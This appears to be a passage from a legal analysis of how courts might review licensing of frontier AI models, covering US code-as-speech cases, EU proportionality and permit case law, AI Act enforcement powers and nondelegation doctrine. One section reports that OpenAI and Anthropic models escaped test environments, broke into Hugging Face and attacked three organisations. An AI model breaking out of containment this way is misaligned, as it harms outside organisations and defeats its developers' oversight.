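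Fletcher decided that the licence restrained speech, so she applied the rules from *Lakewood* and *Freedman*. Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard she thought hardly limited them. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An internal appeal only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and the applicant could not go to court afterwards. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause the kind of immediate disaster the Pentagon Papers test requires.

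Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote, and she left open whether the export rules called for strict or intermediate scrutiny. She also expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and the evidence did not cover it. Yet she refused to leave the rules on object code and hardware in force, because separating them would have meant rewriting the regulations line by line. An agency that puts security hardware, software and technical advice under a single AI licence would risk having the rules on all three struck down together for the same reason.

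Judge Nelson, dissenting, accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas but thought that most people want it for what it does. On that view, exporting code is conduct, and Bernstein could challenge only how the rules affected his own work, not the whole scheme. Judge Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but thought Nelson had a point, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to hear the case.

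### How the encryption dispute ended

Bernstein's victory lasted only until 30 September 1999, when Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion and sent the case to a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges for rehearing. Like the vacated C&P ruling on telephone companies, the opinion no longer binds any court, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

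The larger group of judges never ruled. The Commerce Department issued new rules on 14 January 2000, and the court sent the case back to the original three judges to consider the changes, as Bernstein's lawyer Cindy Cohn announced on 26 January in *Bernstein case remanded to panel* (2000). Both sides then discussed returning it to Judge Patel. The government also wanted the appeals court to cancel her injunction. Bernstein opposed that request in his *Letter Brief* (2000), asking why the government would need it if it no longer meant to enforce the old rules against him. On 11 April the court dismissed the appeal and sent the case back, according to law professor Robert Post (2000).

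*Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Winter, Pace and colleagues, 2002), written for Bernstein, lists four conditions under which the new rules let anyone post encryption source code without a licence. The software had to be source code of the controlled kind, it had to be publicly available, it could not be subject to certain commercial agreements, and the author had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time of publication. A similar exception covered object code compiled from that source code. Bernstein's lawyers also quoted an official who had conceded that "bad guys are going to get encryption" whatever the policy was.

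Bernstein continued his challenge, arguing that the duty to notify the government was impractical for private email and scientific discussions, and that the rules still restricted programs in assembly language, which is close to object code but readable by people. The government replied that he was relying on a literal reading of the rules and ignoring three advisory opinions from the Commerce Department. Judge Patel ruled against him in July 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, attributes the ruling to Bernstein's lack of standing, while other accounts say the dispute was not yet ripe for a decision.

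The encryption cases therefore do not settle whether a duty to notify is constitutional. The government replaced the licence with a notice that needed no approval, which most programmers found acceptable. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped even the notice for most published code that uses standard encryption. A duty to publish a report when releasing a frontier model is closer to the notice than to the licence, though the report takes far more work than emailing a web address.

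The cases also show that an agency can prolong a lawsuit by rewriting its rules. The government did so in 1996 and again in 2000, and each time the plaintiffs had to restart part of their argument. An AI developer could likewise win every ruling, as Bernstein did until 2000, and still need a licence throughout the lawsuit.

### Junger's web page

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but not an electronic version of it.

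In 1998 a trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that encryption software is more a device than an expression of ideas. The Sixth Circuit reversed on 4 April 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The code's function mattered only at the next stage, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it.

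Martin then chose intermediate scrutiny. National security could outweigh free speech, he wrote, but the government needed the kind of evidence that *Turner* requires, and the record did not settle the matter. He sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules as amended in January.

*Junger* is the strongest surviving precedent from the encryption dispute for people who publish source code, and it binds federal trial judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But Martin did not hold the licence invalid or apply the *Freedman* safeguards, so a developer challenging an AI licence in Ohio could use the case to establish only the first step of the argument, that source code is protected speech.

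### Programs that act without a reader

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, took more account of what a program does. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned software that told people when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller advertised it as a system to follow without using any judgment, and the Commission accused him of acting as a trading adviser without registering. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the software's instructions when the seller intended people to follow them that way, so the government could require him to register. A regulator could make a similar argument about an AI agent that places orders or operates machinery with nobody reading its output, but not about a chatbot that answers questions.

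*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) involved code that people could read as well as run. In November 1999 the hacker magazine *2600* posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, with an article about it. Eight film studios sued the publisher, Eric Corley, under a 1998 copyright law that bans supplying tools for breaking such protection. The trial judge ordered Corley to take the program down and stop knowingly linking to other copies.

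The Second Circuit upheld the order. It accepted that both source code and object code can be speech, because a skilled programmer can learn from either. That went further than *Bernstein*, where Fletcher had not decided whether object code was speech. But the judges held that the copyright law targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, not any idea it conveyed, so they applied intermediate scrutiny. Corley argued that the studios could protect their films in less restrictive ways. The court replied that intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method, and it doubted that any alternative would work once the program had spread across the internet.

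The *Corley* ruling helps the government because it allows a ban on publishing a harmful program even though the program is speech. It does not settle whether the government may require a licence, because the copyright law in that case did not make anyone ask an official for permission. The law applied to everyone who supplied a forbidden tool, and a judge heard the evidence before ordering Corley to stop. *Lakewood* limits officials' discretion over licences even where the government could lawfully ban the activity outright, so a New York developer could accept everything in *Corley* and still object that a licensing official had no clear criteria.

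### Printed-gun files

The most recent cases concern files for 3D printers. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take the files down because posting them online might be an unlicensed export. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rule during the case, without deciding whether the company was right. In 2018 the department settled and agreed to let the company publish the files.

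After the settlement, several states persuaded a judge in Seattle to block the federal policy change. In 2020 the Commerce Department took over regulation of the files and required a licence to post any that a 3D printer could use directly to make the main part of a gun. New Jersey had meanwhile threatened to sue the company and then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) traces the dispute from the settlement to the company's challenge to the New Jersey law.

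The company spent years arguing about where the case belonged. It sued in Texas, and a judge there transferred its claims against New Jersey's attorney general to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was a mistake, but by then it had no power over the case and could only ask for its return, which the New Jersey judge declined.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that computer code can be speech but that courts cannot assume it is. The person claiming protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Courts should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose and what the code conveys. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside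 the First Amendment, so laws restricting it would not have to meet even intermediate scrutiny.

Krause disagreed with the comparison in *Junger* between source code and sheet music because a score is useful only for making music, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also disputed the argument that code deserves protection because it contains information. Robbing a bank would teach an onlooker how to rob one, she noted, but the First Amendment does not protect the robbery. Courts had already held that aeronautical charts, although full of information, are more like a compass than a book.

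Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because it had described its files too vaguely. Its complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but did not explain which files New Jersey's law covered, what each one did or what ideas it conveyed. Bernstein, by contrast, had backed his claim with detailed statements from cryptographers. The trial judge had offered Defense Distributed a chance to add the missing details, and it refused. An AI developer could avoid the same defeat by describing who studies or modifies each file it wants to publish, and why.

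Krause did not hold that gun files are unprotected, and she left open how the test applies to design files, which may be neither source code nor object code. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code because it confirmed that code can be speech. Companies in the Third Circuit will still have to prove in each case that their code is speech, which adds cost and delay. Courts also apply the test before they consider prior restraint, so a developer who fails it cannot use *Freedman* or *Lakewood*.

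The company's petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026), claims that the appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. They do disagree, since Martin treated source code as protected in general while Krause asks how people use it. But the thin complaint makes this an awkward case for resolving the disagreement, and the petition also raises the dispute over the transfer. The Court has shown some interest, asking New Jersey to respond after the state initially chose not to (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the justices had not acted on the petition by 2 December.

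### The arms export licence that no court has reviewed

The State Department still licenses exports of "technical data" about weapons, including blueprints, plans and instructions. Sharing the data with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department may refuse a licence for reasons of national security or foreign policy, or whenever it thinks refusal "is otherwise advisable". The rules exempt its decisions from ordinary judicial review, and a deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison. As written, these rules look at least as vulnerable as the ones Fletcher struck down.

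Stagg, a New York law firm that specialises in export controls, challenged the export rules on weapons data. It wanted to give talks and post teaching materials using data already available in bookstores and libraries. The rules exempt published information, but the State Department had said in 2015 that data made public without permission did not qualify. In 2016 a judge accepted that the firm had standing but refused a preliminary injunction. The firm would not say which data it meant to use, so she assumed that the data could be highly sensitive, and she feared that a broad order would seriously damage national security.

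The Second Circuit ended the case in December 2020 without ruling on the licence. Judge Leval (2020), in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*, held that the exemption for published information was clear and that the department could not narrow it by announcing a different interpretation. Combining published documents or changing their appearance did not bring them back under the rules. The firm therefore needed no licence for what it had said it would do, so it could not challenge the licensing system. Leval added that the department could not reopen the question of the firm's plans in a later case.

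The decision protects people who republish what is already in bookstores and libraries, but not people who want to publish new technical data. It leaves some uncertainty about material found only on the internet, an issue the firm raised too late. A similar exemption in an AI statute could make the licence harder to challenge, because plaintiffs who only repost existing files would have no case. The exemption would also let a leak defeat the licence, because anyone could share a model's files once they were lawfully "published" within the meaning of the exemption, however they first became public.

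### Where a developer would sue

A plaintiff can usually sue a federal agency where the plaintiff is based, where the events happened or in Washington, unless Congress has named a particular court. For this purpose a company is based where it has its headquarters, so a Californian developer would not come under the Third Circuit's test just because it was incorporated in Delaware.

Most leading American developers are in California, where no binding appeals decision settles whether publishing code is speech. They could use the reasoning in Fletcher's withdrawn opinion, which a trial judge would be free to adopt or reject. Washington, D.C., has no binding appeals decision either, and the nearest local example is Richey's ruling for the government. An open-source project at a university in Ohio or Michigan would be in a stronger position, because *Junger* settles whether publishing source code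 is speech. It does not settle the question for object code, which Martin described but did not rule on. Model weights are neither source code nor object code, and whether any of these precedents covers them is a separate dispute.

The government can also act under existing export powers without waiting for a new licensing statute, as it did when it took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. A developer who challenges such an action can cite *Near*, *Freedman* and *Lakewood* in any federal court, but must first convince the judge that the government has restrained speech.

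## European review of prior authorisation, 1990 to 2026

Judges in the European Union apply one test, proportionality, to restrictions on both speech and business, but vary how strictly they apply it. American judges must first decide which of the two a licence restrains, because that determines how closely they examine it. EU judges have usually upheld broad product rules challenged by industry, but they have been much stricter with officials who grant or refuse permits without published criteria.

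Two courts in Luxembourg hear these cases. The General Court usually takes a company's challenge first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals and answers questions from national courts. Neither has reviewed a licensing requirement for AI models, because the EU has none. The AI Act of 2024 instead lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigate and fine developers.

### Hormones, phone bills and cigarettes

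In 1988 the EU's predecessor banned certain hormones that farmers used to fatten cattle. Makers and distributors of veterinary medicines argued that the hormones were safe and that a ban would create a black market. The European Court of Justice rejected their challenge in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as *Fedesa* after the industry federation that brought the case.

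CVCE's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture* summarises the judgment's proportionality test. A ban must be suitable for its aim and necessary, which means that lawmakers choosing between several suitable measures must pick the least burdensome. Its disadvantages must also not be excessive compared with the aim.

If courts applied the necessity step literally, many laws would fail, because someone can nearly always think of a milder rule. The Court avoided this by asking only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", because the treaties left farm policy to the political institutions. Ministers had reason to think that a partial ban would need expensive checks that might not work. The Court added that the aim was important enough to justify even heavy losses for some traders.

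Judges later used the same light review outside agriculture. In *Vodafone* (2010), mobile operators challenged an EU cap on what they could charge customers for calls made abroad. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the average call cost €1.15 a minute, more than five times what it cost to provide. The Commission's exhaustive study of the alternatives, made before it proposed the cap, helped to show that the cap was necessary.

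Cigarette makers also lost in *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), where they challenged a ban on menthol and a rule that health warnings cover 65 percent of each side of the packet. In a passage reproduced in Tobacco Control Laws' *R (on the Application of) Philip Morris Brands SARL et al*, the Court held that lawmakers had not "manifestly" exceeded what was appropriate and necessary when they set the size of the warnings.

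A companion case, *Pillbox 38*, is closer to AI licensing. Anyone who wanted to sell a new electronic cigarette had to notify the national authorities and then wait six months. A British seller argued that this was disproportionate. The Court upheld the rule because lawmakers facing scientific uncertainty may act before a risk to health is fully proven. *C-547/14 Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others*, a note on the tobacco cases, records that the rules also survived arguments based on free competition and companies' fundamental rights. The ruling suggests that EU lawmakers could fairly easily adopt a compulsory version of the month-long vetting period that is voluntary under America's June 2026 order.

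### When judges look harder

The light test does not apply to every law. A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everybody's communications for six months to two years so that police could consult them. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 Austrians challenged the directive in their national courts.

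In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice reviewed the Data Retention Directive, which required telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The Court held that lawmakers have less discretion when they interfere seriously with a fundamental right, and that review must then be strict. It accepted that the records could help to catch serious criminals. But the Court struck down the whole directive because it covered people with no connection to crime, set no objective limit on police access and did not require a judge or independent body to approve requests.

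Companies usually invoke a weaker right, the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), Sky was paying several million euros a year for exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football. EU law required it to let the public broadcaster show short news extracts, and capped the fee at the cost of providing access to the signal, which was zero. The Court upheld the rule. It said that public authorities may limit the freedom to conduct a business in many ways for the general interest, and it put the public's access to information ahead of Sky's revenue.

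The freedom to conduct a business still gives companies some protection. In 2011 the Court rejected an order that would have made Scarlet, a Belgian internet provider, filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. A developer could cite *Scarlet* against a licence condition that required it to monitor every conversation with its model, especially since the Court also relied on users' privacy and access to information.

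Free expression would give a developer a better claim to strict review. The Charter protects this right at least as strongly as the European Convention on Human Rights, which a separate court in Strasbourg interprets. The Convention expressly lets governments license broadcasting, television and cinema companies, but does not mention software or publishing. The Strasbourg court can allow prior restraint but examines it with particular care. In 1991 it ruled on British injunctions that stopped newspapers from printing the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former intelligence officer. It accepted the injunctions until the book came out in the United States, but found a violation after that because the information was no longer secret. That reasoning would make it hard to stop Europeans from republishing weights that anyone could already download elsewhere.

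### Permits need criteria known in advance

Permit systems raise a different problem from broad legislation, because an official can apply a reasonable law unreasonably. Spain required shipping companies to get permission before running regular ferries to its islands, and shipowners argued that this obstructed their freedom to provide services across borders. In *Analir* (2001), the Court of Justice held that a country may use such a system only if it is necessary and proportionate. The criteria must be objective, non-discriminatory and known to companies in advance, so that officials cannot use their discretion arbitrarily. Anyone refused permission must be able to go to court.

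In the gambling case *Placanica* (2007), the Court held that a state may not punish somebody for lacking a licence that it refused in breach of EU law. Italy had barred companies listed on a stock exchange from its betting licences, arguing that it could not check all their shareholders for links to organised crime. The rule excluded Stanley, a British bookmaker, which took bets through Italian agents instead. Italy prosecuted the agents for operating without authorisation. The Court held that the blanket exclusion went too far because Italy could have checked the main shareholders.

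Italy then offered a new round of licences but made newcomers keep a minimum distance from existing betting shops. In *Costa and Cifone* (2012), the Court rejected the distance rule because it protected the firms that had benefited from the original exclusion. The nearest AI equivalent would be a clause letting established developers keep their approvals while imposing extra conditions on newcomers. An American judge applying rational basis review might accept any conceivable reason for such a clause, but a European judge would examine whether the government was pursuing its safety aim consistently.

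Delay can also make a permit system unlawful. In 2004 the Court ruled against France's approval system for foods with added vitamins. It held that such a procedure must be easy to use and finish within a reasonable time, and that officials may refuse permission only if they identify a genuine risk to health.

All these cases limited national governments. An EU-wide licence would have to satisfy related principles, such as equal treatment, legal certainty and the right to a hearing and a reasoned decision. *Analir* would apply directly if a member state introduced its own AI licence. The AI Act would be another obstacle, because it aims to stop member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them.

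### Bodies that license their own rivals

In Greece, a motorcycle race needed the consent of ELPA, the national automobile club. ELPA also organised races and sold sponsorship and advertising for them. MOTOE, a non-profit motorcycling association, applied to hold its own races in 2000, received no permission and sued the Greek state for damages.

The Court of Justice ruled in *MOTOE* (2008) that EU competition law forbids a state to give one competitor the power to authorise others' activities unless the state makes that power subject to restrictions, obligations and review. MOTOE did not have to show that ELPA had abused its position, because the conflict of interest was enough. The American start-up suing a verifier would have a harder case, because it would have to prove that there was an agreement to exclude it.

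*European Superleague* (2023) extended the principle to private regulators. Twelve leading football clubs announced a new league in April 2021. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football and also sell the rights to their own tournaments, refused to recognise it and threatened to ban its clubs and players. The Court held that they were abusing a dominant position by requiring approval without transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria and a proper procedure. It did not say that they had to approve the league, and organising bodies may still require permission for good reasons, such as keeping competitions fair and coordinating the calendar.

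A safety body controlled by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore could not decide on its own terms which newcomers may release a model in Europe. It would be in a much stronger legal position if it published its tests, worked to a deadline and allowed appeals to someone independent. The Commission does not sell frontier models, so a start-up could not use *MOTOE* against a licence that the Commission issued.

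### Zalando and Amazon fight their designation

The Digital Services Act of 2022 puts extra duties on websites with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates a site as a "very large online platform", its owner must assess the risks it creates for society, pay for audits and keep a public archive of its advertising. Owners do not need permission to run such a site. But the rule uses size as a proxy for danger, as a computing threshold for frontier models does, and two retailers challenged it on that ground.

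Zalando, a German clothing retailer that sells its own stock and hosts other sellers, argued that only people who saw the other sellers' goods should count as users. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025) records that the Commission had counted more than 83 million. Zalando could not separate the people who saw those goods from those who did not, so the judges let the Commission count them all. The judges also rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*. A developer that cannot document its computing power might likewise have to accept the regulator's estimate.

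Amazon challenged the legislation itself before the General Court of the European Union in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), relying on its freedom to conduct a business, property rights, equal treatment, free expression and privacy. It argued that an online shop does not create the risks to society that a social network does. The court agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's business by adding costs and making it change how it operates. But The Brussels Times' *Amazon may remain subject to additional EU regulations, EU Court rules* reported that the court found the interference justified because very large platforms can spread illegal content and undermine consumer protection.

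Zalando announced an appeal in September 2025, and Amazon announced one in November (AFP, 2025, *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*). The Court of Justice can reconsider only points of law. Unless it disagrees with the lower court, frontier developers will struggle to argue that a numerical threshold is disproportionate merely because it catches some firms that pose little danger.

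### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act requires no approval before a developer releases a model. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) outlines these duties. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of them unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

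The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American bills. The Commission can also designate other models based on test results, the number of users or access to tools. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after it crosses the threshold or learns that it will, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

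Some AI systems face checks before sale, mostly those that are part of products needing outside certification or that identify people from biometric data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the Commission responsible for these checks on the systems it supervises itself. It also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The checks cover finished applications but not the general-purpose models underneath them.

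### The Commission's powers since August 2026

National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the Act, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. Only the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and it has been able to enforce their developers' duties since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission may ask for source code, model weights and the same access that the developer's own employees have, and it may tell the developer to switch off any logging that would track the tests.

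If there is a problem with a model, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the developer reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's rules. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must disclose its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages.

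The Commission's power to order interim measures is the most vulnerable because it appears only in the implementing regulation. In urgent cases, the Commission may use it on the basis of an apparent infringement, before opening formal proceedings, and may keep a model off the market. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. The Commission relied instead on two clauses that let it write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. By contrast, the Digital Services Act grants a similar power directly.

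A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that the Commission may not amend or add to a law when implementing it. The Commission could answer with *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court found that it could order interim measures in competition cases although the relevant regulation did not say so. The Court reasoned that the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. That reasoning suits AI fairly well, but the order here would take a product off the market across a continent, and a court may expect lawmakers to have approved such a power explicitly. This objection resembles the American argument that agencies need clear authority for major decisions.

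### Agents that escaped during tests

The AI Office's first investigations concern models that were still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic later said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

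Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research. Article 2, reproduced by activeMind.legal, excludes models built solely for scientific research, as well as any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, explains that lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from a testing environment.

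The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the organisations the agents attacked were real. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accident. Article 55 is more promising for the Commission because it requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. This argument is strongest if the escaped model was already on sale, or was a new version of one that was. The Commission also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers.

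If the companies win, the Act will not apply to some of the most dangerous stages of a model's lifecycle, which will strengthen the case for a European training licence. A win for the Commission would weaken that case by showing that existing duties already cover development.

### Testing a European approval licence

Suppose the EU amended the Act so that nobody could put a model with systemic risk on the European market without the Commission's approval. The Commission would have 90 days to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons or break into computer systems.

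The EU can legislate only under a power in its treaties. A licence for frontier AI models would probably rest on the power to harmonise the internal market, which supported the caps on phone charges and some tobacco rules. A single approval that allowed a model onto the market in all 27 member states would fit that power well, but a licence for training would fit it less well because training is not a sale. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing for trade between member states. National security remains each member state's responsibility, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research.

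If the EU has the power to require a licence, a court would next ask whether the licence could achieve its aim. Developers would point out that Europeans could still download weights released elsewhere. The hormone makers' warning about a black market did not persuade the Court, so a licence that kept dangerous models out of ordinary commerce would probably count as suitable. Inconsistency would be a bigger problem. If the Commission tested only new models while older ones with the same abilities stayed on sale, a court could doubt that safety was the real aim, as the Court doubted Italy's stated aim in restricting betting shops.

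Necessity is the hardest step because the Commission can already test models, demand changes and fine developers. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the government would have to explain why it cannot use those powers after release. It might answer that a few days of access could cause a disaster. The explanation is much easier for open weights. Lawmakers should study the milder options in advance, as the Commission did before capping phone charges, and explain their choice. The preamble to the July 2026 amendment is an example, as it justifies a new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent. The ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people and requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from the makers of general tools.

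In the final step, judges would weigh the licence's benefits against its burdens, including the delay for small firms. Lawmakers could reduce those burdens with a fixed deadline, low fees for small developers and an exemption for academic work. The licence would probably pass if the judges treated it as a product rule. If they thought it seriously restricted expression or research, they would examine the evidence and safeguards as closely as they did in *Digital Rights Ireland*. They would also look for objective criteria in the statute itself, so a power to refuse "unsafe" models without such criteria would probably fail.

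Even if a licensing law were valid, a court could still annul a bad decision made under it. In 1998 the EU withdrew its authorisation of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that Pfizer sold for use in animal feed, for fear that it would make human infections harder to treat. Pfizer sued and lost in 2002. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, held that regulators did not have to prove the danger was real, but that they needed a scientific assessment and could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The Commission could therefore refuse a licence because tests showed that a model gave usable help with a pathogen, but not merely because it forecast that models of that size might become dangerous.

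The EU would also have trouble letting private verifiers make the decision. The Court held in *Meroni* (1958) that Europe's executive may not delegate wide discretion to outside bodies, though it may delegate closely defined tasks that it supervises. An independent verification organisation could test models and report the results, but the Commission would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

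### Suing in Luxembourg

If the Commission refuses a developer authorisation, fines it or orders it to withdraw a model, the developer can sue in the General Court, wherever it is based. It has two months to do so, plus a short extension for distance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that every Commission decision under it is open to review. The judges can also raise or lower a fine.

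Companies can almost never ask the General Court to annul a statute directly. Under *Plaumann* (1963), a company must show that a measure affects it as distinctively as if the measure had been addressed to it. The importer in that case could not challenge a decision about import duties on clementines because anybody could start importing them. A start-up shut out by an asset rule would therefore need to apply for a licence, be refused, sue over the refusal and argue in that lawsuit that the statute is invalid. Amazon used this route, and the court rejected objections from the Council, the Commission and a consumer group that its claim was inadmissible. In the United States, such a start-up can sometimes challenge a speech licensing requirement without applying for a licence.

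A company's other option is to sue in a national court, which cannot annul an EU law and so must refer serious doubts about its validity to the Court of Justice. EU Law Radar's *Case C-547/14, Philip Morris Brands* describes how Philip Morris and British American Tobacco started in London by contesting Britain's duty to implement the tobacco directive. This route works only if a national authority has taken, or must take, some action that the company can contest. If the Commission ran a licensing scheme alone, a national judge might have nothing to review.

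A hospital that lost access to a withdrawn model would probably fail the *Plaumann* test for standing, since anybody could have been a customer. It could ask to join the developer's lawsuit, as a German online retailers' association joined Amazon's. Member states can challenge an EU law without proving any special interest, provided they sue within two months, so a country that hosted an open-weight developer might be that developer's most useful ally.

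If the Commission failed to answer an application, the developer could formally call on it to act, wait two months and then sue. If the developer won, the Commission would have to decide on the application but could still refuse it.

These court challenges take time. Zalando filed its case on 27 June 2023 and waited more than two years for a judgment, while Amazon waited 28 months. The General Court can move faster. It took eight months to reject a challenge by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to its designation under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance then appealed.

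The licence requirement would normally stay in force while the court heard the challenge. A judge can suspend a measure if the company has a serious case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and if the balance of interests favours suspension. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of advertising, but six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the order. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but found that the duty did not threaten its survival and that a suspension could delay the Act's aims for years. A small developer with a single model could argue more strongly that a licence requirement threatened its survival, but the Commission would answer that suspending the requirement risked far greater harm to the public than suspending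 the advertising archive.

Companies rarely win compensation because they must prove that a sufficiently serious breach of EU law directly caused their loss. The French manufacturer Schneider Electric claimed well over a billion euros and proved that the Commission had violated its rights in blocking its merger in 2001. In 2009 the Court of Justice allowed Schneider to recover only the cost of taking part in a second merger review.

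## Limits on delegated power, 2019 to 2026

American judges have no general proportionality test, but they can ask whether an official had the power to make a decision. Since 2019 the Supreme Court has made it much harder for federal agencies to show that they had it, though the Court has not struck down any statute for delegating too much power.

A developer can use the recent rulings to challenge different parts of a licensing scheme. A nondelegation claim challenges the statute, and a win would end the licence until Congress wrote a new law. A claim under the major questions doctrine or *Loper Bright* (2024) challenges the agency's reading of the statute, and if the developer won, Congress could still grant the power in clearer words. A claim under *Jarkesy* (2024) challenges the way an agency imposes fines, and a win would only move the case to court.

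### *Gundy* and the call for a stricter test

In 2006 Congress created a national registration system for sex offenders and let the Attorney General decide how it applied to about half a million people convicted before the law passed. A federal court convicted one of them, Herman Gundy, of failing to register in New York. He argued that Congress had let the country's chief prosecutor write the criminal law.

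In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court voted 5–3 to reject a nondelegation challenge to the federal sex offender registration law. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as requiring the Attorney General to register people convicted before its passage as soon as feasible, which left him little discretion. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would support reconsidering the intelligible principle test if a majority were willing.

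Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined, proposed replacing the existing test with a stricter one. Congress would have to make the policy decisions that govern private conduct, but it could let officials fill in details, make a rule depend on facts that officials find, or assign another branch duties it already has, such as some in foreign affairs. Justice Kavanaugh, who had not taken part in the case, wrote a few months later that the dissent deserved further consideration. By then, five justices had shown an interest in a stricter test.

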